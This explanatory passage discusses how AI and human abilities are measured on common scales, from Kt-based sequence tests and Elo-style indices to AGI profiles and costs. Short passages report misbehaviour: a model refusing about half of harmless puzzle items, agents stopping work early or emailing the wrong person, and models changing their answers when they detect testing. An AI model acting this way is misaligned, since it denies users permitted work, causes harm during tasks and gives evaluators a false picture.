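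The levels just below the limit are unstable because they depend on very few people. If the only person who can solve an item teaches 999 others how, its level falls from 9.9 to 6.9, although the item hasn't changed.

In practice, direct measurement stops much earlier. At base 10, researchers would need a random sample of about 300,000 people from around the world to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one who can solve a level-5 item. At base 32, they would need about three million for level 4. The ADeLe rubrics currently stop at 5+, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge they have very few good items at that level. They expect to need higher levels as AI improves, but those levels would require either extrapolating the fitted line or defining difficulty without reference to people.

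### The metre and the human foot

Romero and colleagues defend using human performance to build a scale and then measuring people on it, which may seem circular. They compare this to taking the average length of a human foot as a unit, then using it to measure individual feet and other objects. They also compare their scale with the metre, which was originally one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. They argue that the choice of reference matters less than how well the instrument then measures people and machines.

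This answers the basic charge of circularity, because any group can score high or low once researchers have fixed the scale. Romero and colleagues give the example of well-educated PISA pupils, who might be above the world average in metacognition but below it in everyday knowledge.

The choice of reference population may also matter little for hard items. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that including babies and people with cognitive decline makes "human level" easier for AI to reach. But suppose only 60 percent of the world population are adults who can read, and 1 percent of those adults, and nobody else, can solve an item. The item is at level 2 if only those who can read are counted and at level 2.2 if everyone is. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the models' estimates.

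The comparison with length is weaker at the top of the scale. We can measure something much longer than a foot by laying foot-long rulers end to end, but no similar operation combines a level-4 item and a level-6 item into a level-10 item. Giving someone both items to solve mainly increases the Volume.

The foot analogy also leaves out another kind of circularity. A language model rates what the items demand, language models estimate how many people could solve them, and the scale is meant to measure language models. If a difficult text is easy for the models and they therefore overestimate how many people could understand it, they will place it too low on the scale. An AI system that understands the text will then appear less far ahead of people than it is.

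Testing people could reveal such errors, at least for moderately hard items. Among 1,000 randomly chosen people, about ten should solve an item at level 2. Samples from Egypt, Indonesia and other countries where the estimates failed would be especially useful, because they would show how inaccurately the models represent the world's population.

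## How can a test measure what no human can do?

A scale based on how many people succeed cannot rank tasks at which everyone fails. Examiners can still mark answers to such tasks, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Researchers have tried to measure how hard these tasks are by comparing machines with one another and by calculating difficulty from the tasks themselves.

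### 167 years to find, 28 minutes to check

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, went unproved for 167 years. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At ten seconds a line, a person would need more than five years without a break to read it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checking program accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

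People still had to make sure the computer was checking the right statement. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the standard Lean statement of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been mathematically proven unable to accept a false proof.

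The result goes beyond anything in the human record, but it provides no unit of difficulty. Two systems that prove the hypothesis get the same score, and so do two that fail, even if one came close. The 167 years depend on how many people worked on the problem and with what tools, and the 17 million lines depend partly on how economical the proof is. Hernández-Orallo points out that even where checking is reliable, nobody knows how difficult a theorem is until someone has proved it.

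### Ratings from contests between machines

One way to continue a scale past people is to let machines compete. The Elo system predicts the share of the points that player A will take from player B:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the players' ratings, and a draw counts as half a point. If two chess programs have ratings of 3,500 and 3,400, the exponent is −0.25 and E is 0.64, so the higher-rated program should score about 64 points in 100 games, and its rating rises if it scores more.

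Only differences between ratings affect the prediction, so adding 1,000 to every rating would not change any predictions. Games between people and programs tie the programs' ratings to human ones. But a person rated 800 points below a program should score only about 1 percent of the available game points, so a few games between them reveal little about the size of the gap. Ratings far above human level are therefore tied to human ones indirectly, through a chain of programs that have each played others a little weaker or stronger.

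Elo can also rate a puzzle, if each attempt counts as a game between the solver and the puzzle. But the method doesn't work when nobody has solved the puzzle. Suppose ten programs rated 3,400 all fail. If the puzzle's rating were 3,800, the chance of ten failures would be about 39 percent. At 4,200 it would be about 90 percent, and at 5,000 about 99.9 percent. The higher the rating, the better it fits the results, so there is no best estimate.

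### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Most AI models never play one another, but many have taken some of the same tests. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using the item response method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them.

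Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Differences between models are meaningful, but Epoch AI describes absolute values as "meaningless by themselves", so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable. A ten-point gain is supposed to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

No person has an ECI score. The index's main link to people is METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared the two measures, capability accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. At the index's launch, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon, so the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would correspond to a horizon about 16 times as long.

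The index also needs some models to succeed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says that the index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them. If every model scored zero on a benchmark, the results would show only that it was hard, as with the unsolved chess puzzle. Both scales can rank machines that are far ahead of people, but neither can measure how hard an unsolved task is.

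### Difficulty as a length of search

In October 2026, Hernández-Orallo published a test that calculates the difficulty of its items before anyone attempts them. He calls the test C-test ONE, after the letter-series test he co-developed in 1998. Each item is a sequence that the test-taker has to continue. The examiner generates the sequence from a rule, and the test-taker has to work backwards from the sequence to the rule. The examiner therefore knows the answer without having to solve the problem.

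The measure of difficulty is Levin's Kt:

Kt = min (length of the program in bits + log₂ of its running time)

The Kt of an answer is the minimum, over all programs that produce it, of the program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time in steps. Kt is useful here because it indicates how long universal search would take to find the answer. Universal search runs every possible program and gives shorter ones more time, so it finds a solution that is l bits long and runs for τ steps after at most about 2^l × τ steps. If the program that gives the minimum is 20 bits long and runs for 1,024 steps, the answer's Kt is 30 bits, and the search takes at most about 2^30, or a billion, steps.

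Adding 20 bits multiplies this maximum by 2^20, so a 50-bit item could take about a million times as much blind search as a 30-bit item. A test-taker who recognises the pattern needs far less search, so bits describe the worst case rather than the work a person or an AI model actually does.

The original C-test measured programs on a very simple computer, where even listing the months of the year would take a long program. C-test ONE uses a language model as the reference machine, so a "program" can be a phrase such as "month names reversed". The main reference model is Qwen3-14B, a small model that anyone can download.

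A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A token with a probability of one in eight takes 3 bits to encode, and one with a probability of one in 1,024 takes 10. The length of a description is the total number of bits for its tokens, so familiar phrases add less length than strange ones. The running time is the number of tokens the model generates while working out the answer.

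The reference model receives the first terms of the sequence before the description, so the description only has to supply what those terms don't already show. If the model can continue the sequence without help, the description adds nothing and only the running time counts.

### When a sequence has one right answer

As with his earlier letter series, Hernández-Orallo accepts an item only if all rules of similar complexity that fit the terms shown give the same continuation. He calls these items "unquestionable". One begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday".

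The rule alternates between Michelin restaurant ratings, basic tastes and days of the week. The first 13 terms include four tastes (sweet, sour, salty and bitter), and the 14th term is "umami". Measured with Qwen3-14B, the shortest description of the whole sequence is 131.5 bits long. A rival rule's description must be at least 20.6 bits longer, which is the length of the shortest phrase that adds an exception. Without this margin, "the same rule, except for the next term" could count as a serious alternative.

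After five terms, the item fails this test because the rule "repeat these five terms" takes 138.9 bits, which is below the limit of 152.1. After 13 terms, every competing rule that the pipeline found takes at least 165.0 bits, so test-takers see 13 terms.

Qwen3-14B could not continue the sequence on its own. It went from "bitter" back to "sweet", because the terms shown contain only four tastes. The hint "basic tastes" didn't help, but "5 basic tastes" did. That hint contributes 31.6 bits and the 1,184 tokens of working contribute 10.2, for a difficulty of 41.8 bits.

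The filter misses some ambiguous items. One item shows "1 mary, 2 had, 3 a, 4 little, 5 lamb", and the official answer goes back to "6 mary". Several models continued the nursery rhyme instead, which is at least as reasonable. Hernández-Orallo found three such items among the 51 in the final set, all below 150 bits.

### From 151 rules to 51 items

A second language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote the rules, along with alternative descriptions and rivals. Each item then had to pass three filters.

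| Stage | Requirement | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | Gemini writes a rule and its sequence | 151 |
| Valid | Gemini, starting afresh from the rule, reproduces the sequence twice | 107 |
| Unquestionable | No rival rule costs nearly as little | 71 |
| Certified | Qwen3-14B continues the sequence correctly, with a description if it needs one | 51 |

The certification stage allows a weak model to set problems for stronger ones. Qwen3-14B can read a description of the rule and follow it, so it doesn't have to discover the rule itself. For 15 of the 51 items, it needed no description.

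One of the hardest items shows how much harder it can be to find a rule than to follow it. It begins "red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71, blue 81, pink 21". The colours are those of the snooker balls in order of value. Each number is found by multiplying the term's position by the ball's value, squaring the result, adding up the digits, adding the position, reversing the digits and halving the answer if it is even. Brown is the fourth term and is worth 4 points, so 4 × 4 = 16, 16² = 256, 2 + 5 + 6 = 13, 13 + 4 = 17, and 17 reversed is 71.

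Anyone who knows this rule can check a term in a minute with a calculator. Qwen3-14B needed the full rule and about 6,000 tokens, which puts the item at 303 bits. The twelve AI models tested each saw 60 terms and had three attempts. Most continued the colours correctly, but none of the 36 attempts got the numbers right.

### How twelve models did

The twelve models ranged from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each had to give the next five terms of every sequence, and an attempt counted only if all five were correct.

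| Difficulty | Items | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 bits | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 bits | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 bits | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 bits | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 bits | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, where −1 would mean that every harder item had a lower success rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.87 to −0.67. This is good evidence that the calculated difficulties predict which items models fail, especially because the calculation did not use the twelve models' answers.

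It is weaker evidence for Kt in particular. Counting the characters in the description that minimizes Kt for the whole sequence gives a correlation of −0.70. Leaving out the running time changes the correlation by only 0.01, because even a million tokens would add 20 bits. Longer rules are clearly harder to discover, but measuring how much Kt adds beyond length would take a much larger set of items.

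Hernández-Orallo also fitted a curve to each model's results and defined its ability as the difficulty at which its success rate falls to 50 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol's ability is about 160 bits and Claude Haiku 4.5's is about 87. Across the ten models that have ECI scores, the rank correlation between ability and ECI was +0.76. This agreement is encouraging because ECI covers a much wider range of tasks. But the ten models range from cheap, small ones to leading ones, which almost any sensible test would separate.

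Refusals complicate some individual scores. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of 213 attempts, perhaps because cryptic sequences resemble efforts to bypass its safety filters. Hernández-Orallo therefore used a version that passes refused requests to another model, which supplied roughly two fifths of the replies listed as Fable's. The correlation of −0.79 stays the same if the remaining refusals count as missing answers instead of failures.

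### How secure is the top of the scale?

GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted curve falls below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest item is at 380. Hernández-Orallo calls this range the model's "supra-intelligence window", where the test can still measure much stronger systems. Only ten items lie in it, at 192, 201, 202, 213, 237, 242, 255, 303, 303 and 380 bits. No item would fall between two systems with abilities of 310 and 370 bits.

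The curve is also uncertain because there are so few items. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten, or 20 percent, on most of its attempts. The 95 percent confidence interval for that rate is 3 to 56 percent, so the true rate could be well above one third.

Some of the ten items are also easier than their position suggests. Kt is the lowest value, in bits, among all descriptions that work, but the researcher can only report the lowest value the search found. A longer search can lower the reported figure but never raise it. Two items, at 237 and 242 bits, rank high because lists such as the days of the week or the colours of the rainbow had to be spelled out for Qwen3-14B. The six strongest models solved the first on 78 percent of attempts and the second on 61 percent.

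The ranking of the hardest items is unreliable too. One of the 36 attempts at the 380-bit item succeeded, while five of the items ranked below it were never solved. We can conclude that most of these ten items are hard for the models of 2026, but not that a 380-bit item is harder than a 303-bit one.

This weakness can be fixed by producing new items, which also can't have leaked into anyone's training data. Hernández-Orallo estimates that producing 100 valid items and processing them with one reference model takes about 45 hours on a single modest graphics processor. The harder limit is that the test can include only rules that the reference model, Qwen3-14B, is able to follow. Rules too complicated for it are excluded, even if a stronger model could follow them.

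### The same sequence in another model's bits

Hernández-Orallo repeated the process with two other reference models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning. One item begins "yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5". Each term is the name of a month spelled backwards, cut to three letters and followed by its number, so June gives "enu6". All three reference models certified it:

| Reference model | Description it needed | Difficulty |
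|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | "Month names reversed" | 50 bits |
| Qwen3-8B | The full rule | 114 bits |
| Phi-4-reasoning | The full rule | 128 bits |

For the same sequence, a gap of 77 bits changes the length of the worst-case search by a factor of more than 10^23. The difficulty of a single item can therefore depend heavily on how well one small model happens to perform with a short hint.

Rankings of the test-takers were much more stable, with rank correlations of 0.92, 0.95 and 0.99 between the abilities measured with the three reference models. Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that some reference machine can distort any ranking, but these three language models did not behave like the artificial machines in its proof. Since all three learned from large amounts of human text, their agreement doesn't show how a very different machine would rank the test-takers.

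The abilities measured with different reference models were also roughly proportional. A model's ability measured with Qwen3-8B was about 1.46 times its ability measured with Qwen3-14B, and the fitted lines passed close to the origin. We would expect this of a ratio scale on which changing the reference model only changes the unit.

The interpretation as search is less robust to the conversion. Twenty bits measured with Qwen3-14B become about 29 with Qwen3-8B, which raises the factor from about a million to about 600 million. A claim of "a million times more search" therefore needs to name the reference model.

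Only Qwen3-14B certified the ten hardest items, so no other model has confirmed the top of the scale. The hardest item Qwen3-8B certified is at 190 bits, but GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate would not fall to one third until 283 bits. Qwen3-8B could not follow enough difficult rules to certify items hard enough for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Language, culture and sequences

Using a language model makes difficulty depend on knowledge as well as reasoning. The items are in English and draw mostly on Western culture, including snooker, nursery rhymes and the ranks of the British peerage. In the sequence about tastes, a person who had learned that there are four basic tastes would wrongly answer "sweet", even if they fully understood the pattern. "Sweet" was also the most common wrong answer among the AI models.

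Hernández-Orallo considers shared knowledge a legitimate part of what the test measures, and notes that researchers could build versions for other languages and cultures. In contrast, he says, SuperARC, a test that Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues published in 2026, uses a fixed set of mostly binary sequences to exclude cultural knowledge. He describes its main finding as that language models asked for the pattern in a sequence usually just reproduce the sequence, and objects that the test doesn't rule out rival continuations.

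He wrote a competing test, so his description may not be neutral, but the objection is reasonable. A test that uses the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, for example, needs an argument for why one continuation is right. SuperARC's use of binary digits also has an advantage, because they favour no country's schools or games. But a test made of binary digits measures less of what people use in everyday problems, while C-test ONE makes it hard to tell a failure to reason from a missing fact.

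Both tests consist of sequences, and a system could be excellent at continuing sequences but poor at planning, negotiating or running an experiment. Hernández-Orallo suggests extending the method to small games, where Kt would measure the simplest successful strategy instead of the simplest description of the game.

### No people have taken the test

Hernández-Orallo states that he conducted no experiments with people, so no human results support his claim that the method can produce items before any human can solve them. The twelve AI models in the study mostly could not solve the items above 190 bits, but nobody knows how many of those items people could solve.

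Some test items meant to be beyond human ability may not be. Suppose a person guesses that the numbers in the snooker sequence come from six arithmetic steps in a row, and can think of 20 possibilities for each step. A home computer could test all 64 million combinations against the 60 known terms fairly quickly. That is about 26 bits of search, far below the item's 303 bits. Guessing the form of the rule may be most of the difficulty, but people who enjoy puzzles might well guess it. The result would also depend on whether they could use a computer and how long they had.

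The human results for the original C-test don't fill this gap, because its difficulties came from a different reference machine. It also isn't safe to convert bits into ECI points, ECI points into time horizons and time horizons into human working time. Each step relies on a correlation among AI models, and we lack human times for the long tasks where the conversion would matter most.

Researchers could compare people with the model directly by giving them the same sequences under stated conditions, preferably with one group using computers and one without. They could then fit the same curve to the answers and express each group's ability in bits. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 160 bits, would have a measured lead over skilled puzzle solvers with computers if they scored 120, but would be well behind if they scored 250.

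Such a study could locate people on the scale, but it could not confirm the distances between difficulty levels above theirs. If everyone failed both a 250-bit item and a 350-bit item, their answers would not show which was harder. To compare such items, the test would have to rely on the calculated difficulties and on results from stronger machines.

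## What does a score say about machine and human capabilities?

A person and a machine with the same test score earned the same number of marks on those questions. Any wider conclusion depends on how each earned them. Psychologists can infer a lot about a person from a short test, but the same inference can fail completely for a machine.

### A student project that passed IQ tests

In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe reported that a small program had scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. The program was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester. It had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words, according to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012).

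The program handled only two kinds of question. When a letter or number was missing from a series, it tried a fixed set of patterns, such as square numbers or repeated multiplication. One of the harder series it could continue was 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it plus 2. When a question asked for letters that would complete several words, it searched its word list. For all other questions, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the score that random guessing would earn on average.

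The program also did slightly better than people on the C-test, the letter-series test based on complexity theory. So calculating an item's difficulty mathematically doesn't guarantee that the item measures the same thing in people and machines.

In 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged IBM's Watson, which had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, to take a specially designed set of IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agreed that experts could find questions that the average person passes and the 2003 program fails. But the experts would be choosing questions because current machines fail them, and would have to replace the questions whenever machines improved. Websites do the same with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that visitors type to prove they are human, and nobody considers a CAPTCHA an intelligence test.

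### Validity and measurement invariance

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it names. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) define this as requiring that the ability exists and that differences in it cause differences in the scores. The 2003 program shows how the second condition can fail. Deleting its check for one type of series would lower its IQ score, and adding a routine for odd-one-out questions would raise it, but neither change would affect its general ability to reason much.

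Measurement invariance means that the test works the same way in both groups:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

A test score means the same thing for people and machines only if, once we know a test-taker's ability, learning which group it belongs to doesn't change the answers we expect. Suppose a test has ten number series and ten questions about everyday situations. People who score 12 typically get six of each right, while programs that score 12 get all ten series and two of the everyday questions right. No single level of ability predicts both patterns, so a score of 12 doesn't mean the same thing for the two groups.

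Sühr and colleagues illustrate this with a statement from a personality questionnaire, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is meant to measure open-mindedness. Among 470 people, the statement had a loading of 0.60 on that trait, so open-mindedness accounted for 0.60², or 36 percent, of the variation in their answers to it. When the researchers gave the questionnaire 100 times to a 2023 version of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, and open-mindedness accounted for about 6 percent of the variation.

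Comparing average scores could have hidden this difference. In one human sample, the averages for the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale of 1 to 5. The questionnaire includes statements with opposite meanings, so a program that answers 4 to everything gets 4 for being outgoing and, after the scorer reverses the scale, 2 for being quiet. Its average is 3, which is within the range of the human averages.

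This is good evidence against using that questionnaire on that model, but weaker evidence about ability tests or newer models. Sühr and colleagues also treat 100 runs of one model as if they were 100 people, which they acknowledge is open to dispute.

Invariance can fail even when all the test-takers are machines. MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Improving by ten percentage points adds about 176 right answers in law but only 30 in chemistry. A developer could therefore raise a model's average considerably by training it on legal questions, though few people would say the model had become more intelligent. The test's language also matters. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared language models' results on a maths test in English and ten other languages. After putting the languages on a common scale, it found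 that, on average, 48 percent of the questions it examined were significantly easier or harder than in English.

Sühr and colleagues call for new tests designed for AI systems and validated on them. They acknowledge that it's unclear what would count as a representative sample of AI systems, since thousands of models derive from a few originals and new ones appear constantly. A test made for machines can also have validity problems. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a questionnaire designed for language models and still found that the models' descriptions of themselves didn't match their behaviour. A test calibrated only on AI systems also can't show how they compare with people.

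### Do people and models find the same questions hard?

One good reason to keep giving machines human tests is that some results are useful whatever ability produced them. If an AI system translates 95 of 100 contracts correctly and a professional translates 90, a law firm can use that result without deciding whether the system is intelligent.

Human tests would also be more informative if the same questions were hard for both people and machines. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* checked whether they are by treating 21 language models as a class of students. It compared how hard each exam question was for the models with how hard it had been for real test-takers.

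| Exam | Rank correlation between human and model difficulty | Hardest third for people: share that over 90% of models solved | Easiest third for people: share that most models failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70% | 0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 26% | 0% |
| SAT maths | 0.39 | 32% | 1.3% |

The correlations between difficulty for people and difficulty for models are weak, particularly in medicine, where almost every model found most of the hardest questions for people easy. One reason is that over 90 percent of the models solved 76 percent of the medical questions, so most of the questions differed little in difficulty for the models. Other studies found more agreement. *RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.52 between people's difficulty ratings for maths problems and models' accuracy, and *HUME*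 (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between human and model performance across 19 combinations of task and language.

How hard people find a question is therefore a rough guide to whether models will fail it. The last column of the table is more encouraging, because models hardly ever failed questions that people found easy. But these are exam questions, and examiners don't test abilities they can assume people have. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that ordinary IQ tests leave out elements of intelligence that almost all people share.

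Employers and courts expect a person who passes the bar exam to know that lawyers must not invent court cases. GPT-4 passed the exam too, but Sühr and colleagues report that a US judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases generated by AI. The exam score may accurately measure how well the model answers exam questions, but it is a mistake to infer that the model can do everything else a qualified lawyer can.

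### One total or a profile?

A capability profile reports a separate score for each ability. The table shows why a total can't replace it.

| | System A | System B | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Maths | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Memory | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Vision | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If a job requires scores of at least 50 in both reading and memory, only the person can do it. As with Υ, the order of the totals also depends on the weights. A leads if reading and maths count double, and B leads if memory and vision do instead.

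*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that gives both a total score and a profile across ten abilities. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes the abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on a century of test results, and weights each at 10 percent.

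| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Maths | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

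Both models are now out of date, but their profiles show how uneven an AI system's abilities can be. GPT-5 scored full marks in maths and zero for storing new memories, such as the name of someone it met the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such a gap by giving a model a very long text to refer to. The model then uses working memory in place of stored memories, which becomes impractical when a task takes weeks.

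The total can't measure superhuman ability because no ability can contribute more than 10 percent. GPT-5 already had the maximum in maths for problems up to calculus, so Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, could not score higher there. A system that far surpassed people in all ten abilities would get 100 percent, the same as one that only just met the standard. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all areas of interest.

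The limit's one advantage is that a system can reach 100 percent only by getting full marks for every ability, so a total of 100 percent shows the whole profile. Because lower totals don't, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the profile, giving the example of a system that scores 90 percent but can't store memories. They also say that 100 percent represents someone who has mastered all the tested abilities, so an ordinary graduate could well fall short of it.

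*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this approach with a precise reference group and well-tested human measures, but notes that researchers still have to decide how to adapt the tests, weight the abilities and combine the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the scores using a family of averages that penalise uneven profiles. With a geometric mean, for example, systems A and B would score 52 and the person would still score 60. This identifies uneven systems but gives A and B the same score despite their opposite strengths.

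### Generality instead of intelligence

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that AI researchers should measure generality instead of intelligence. Generality here means a system's expected performance across a stated distribution of tasks. Measuring it doesn't require a fixed list of tasks that represent intelligence, or a hidden property that explains success on all of them.

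They support this by comparing models' scores on the ARC puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. People often preferred the model with the lower ARC score. This shows that ARC scores are a poor guide to popularity, but it is weaker evidence that ARC fails to measure ability, because people may also prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one.

Dhar and colleagues also object to relying on averages, because two systems with the same average can differ in how their success changes with difficulty. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. System C solves every task below 5 and none above it, while system D solves half of the tasks at every difficulty. Both average 50 percent, but C is reliable on easy tasks, while D may fail a task of any difficulty.

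Their measure of generality is 1 divided by the spread of a system's successes across difficulty levels. It gives C about 0.31 and D about 0.15, which fits the intuition that C is more predictable. But a system that solves every task from difficulty 0 to 10 gets only 0.11, because its successes are spread more widely. A system that solves only the tasks above difficulty 5 gets 0.31, the same as C. A single number for generality is as easy to misread as an average, so evaluators would do better to publish the whole curve.

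Dhar and colleagues start from an average that has the same form as Υ, so someone still has to choose the weights. Dropping the word "intelligence" removes only a claim about what causes the scores.

### Should a score include the cost?

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence ignores how much computation an agent uses. They argue that if limited resources are an unavoidable fact of life, a definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, they add, it would be odd to say that the resulting machines were not intelligent. They also point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Agents that learn from little experience do score higher on their measure, Υ, because a slow learner misses rewards while it is learning.

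Some definitions of intelligence include efficiency. Ray Kurzweil describes intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) focuses on how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills, and suggests that future definitions could add computation, time and energy. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that efficiency varies over the course of learning. One student may improve faster in the first week and another in the second, so their ranking depends on when the examiner tests them.

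The rat example is a good argument against including resource use in the definition of intelligence. But a test still has to set limits, and those limits can determine whether a person or an AI system scores higher on the same problems.

| Conditions | Person | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes per problem | 30% | 50% |
| Eight hours per problem | 75% | 60% |
| Eight hours, one person against five AI copies | 75% | 99% |
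| Eight hours, five people against five AI copies | 99.9% | 99% |

The lead changes with every row. If the person costs $60 an hour and the AI system costs $10 for eight hours, a budget of $10 per problem buys ten minutes of the person's time or eight hours of the AI system's, and the AI system would win by 60 to 30.

The last two rows assume that the attempts are independent and that someone can recognise a correct answer. Copies of one model may all fail on the same problems, in which case five copies would still score 60 percent. Five people with different training are less likely to share all their mistakes.

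Time limits make a large difference in some real tests. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write tasks for training another model, raised one agent's limit from 45 minutes to three hours. The agent's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, mainly because it could try out its drafts on that model and adjust their difficulty. *Into the Unknown* (2026) found that on open research problems, an agent's longer attempts were no better than its shorter ones. However, the agents chose how long to work, so the result doesn't show what a stricter limit would have done.

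Agents may also stop before their time runs out. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, when a person might have kept improving the paper. For another test, researchers told the model to continue each time it stopped early. That gives a better estimate of what the model can do, but is less representative of what it does without those instructions.

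Differences in tools also complicate comparisons between machines and people. The 2003 program could use its word list during the IQ tests, while a person would not normally be allowed a dictionary. Costs also change quickly. According to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), the cheapest run that solved at least 60 percent of one coding test cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 in August 2025. A cost comparison can therefore reverse within months, even if the scores stay the same.

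### From a score to a ranking or a prediction

The safest conclusion from a score is that one system did better than another on these tasks under these conditions. Even that conclusion requires comparable conditions and enough questions to rule out luck. Sühr and colleagues cite studies that rebuilt well-known image-recognition tests with new pictures and found that the models' accuracy changed considerably but their ranking stayed much the same. This stability depends on the models having learned from the same data, so a machine's lead over people on one test may not carry over to another.

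Using a score to predict performance on new tasks requires evidence that similar scores have predicted such performance in similar systems. ADeLe's demand ratings have passed a check of this kind for several AI models. Correlations found in people can't replace this evidence, because a programmer can build a machine that fails easy questions and answers hard ones, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out. Rewording the questions, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, also helps in case the system saw the originals during training.

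### From a score to a job or a danger

An AI agent needs more than a high average score to replace a worker. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tests agents on 690 office tasks. The best agent completed 43 percent in 2024, and Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7 percent in 2026, at about 36 cents per task. But Claude Fable 5 also took a harmful action, such as emailing the wrong person, in 1.9 percent of tasks, which would be about one a day at 50 tasks a day. An employer would want to know how often the current staff make such mistakes, what the mistakes cost and whether anyone would catch them in time.

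The tasks also have to resemble the job. *APEX-Agents* (2026) criticises earlier tests as narrow and contrived. Its 480 tasks come with project files and software, and experienced professionals estimated that each would take one to two hours. These tasks are much closer to professional work, but a job lasts for months and its tasks depend on one another. If a project needs 20 tasks to go right and each has an independent 97.7 percent chance of success, the project has a 63 percent chance of success.

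Hendrycks and colleagues say their AGI score doesn't directly predict automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

A system's most dangerous ability can matter more for risk than its average ability. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI capable of causing a pandemic or attacking critical infrastructure could arrive before AGI, so a low total score does not show that a system is safe. A low score on a test of the dangerous ability is better evidence, but only if the testers allowed as much time and as many tools as a determined attacker would have.

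A system's ability also doesn't show how it will behave. Asking it how it would behave is unreliable, because models may detect that they are being tested and change their answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites research in which models' descriptions of their personalities shifted towards socially desirable answers by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they answered more questions. Judging risk therefore requires evidence of how the system acts and whether the safeguards work.

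### Testing people and AI together

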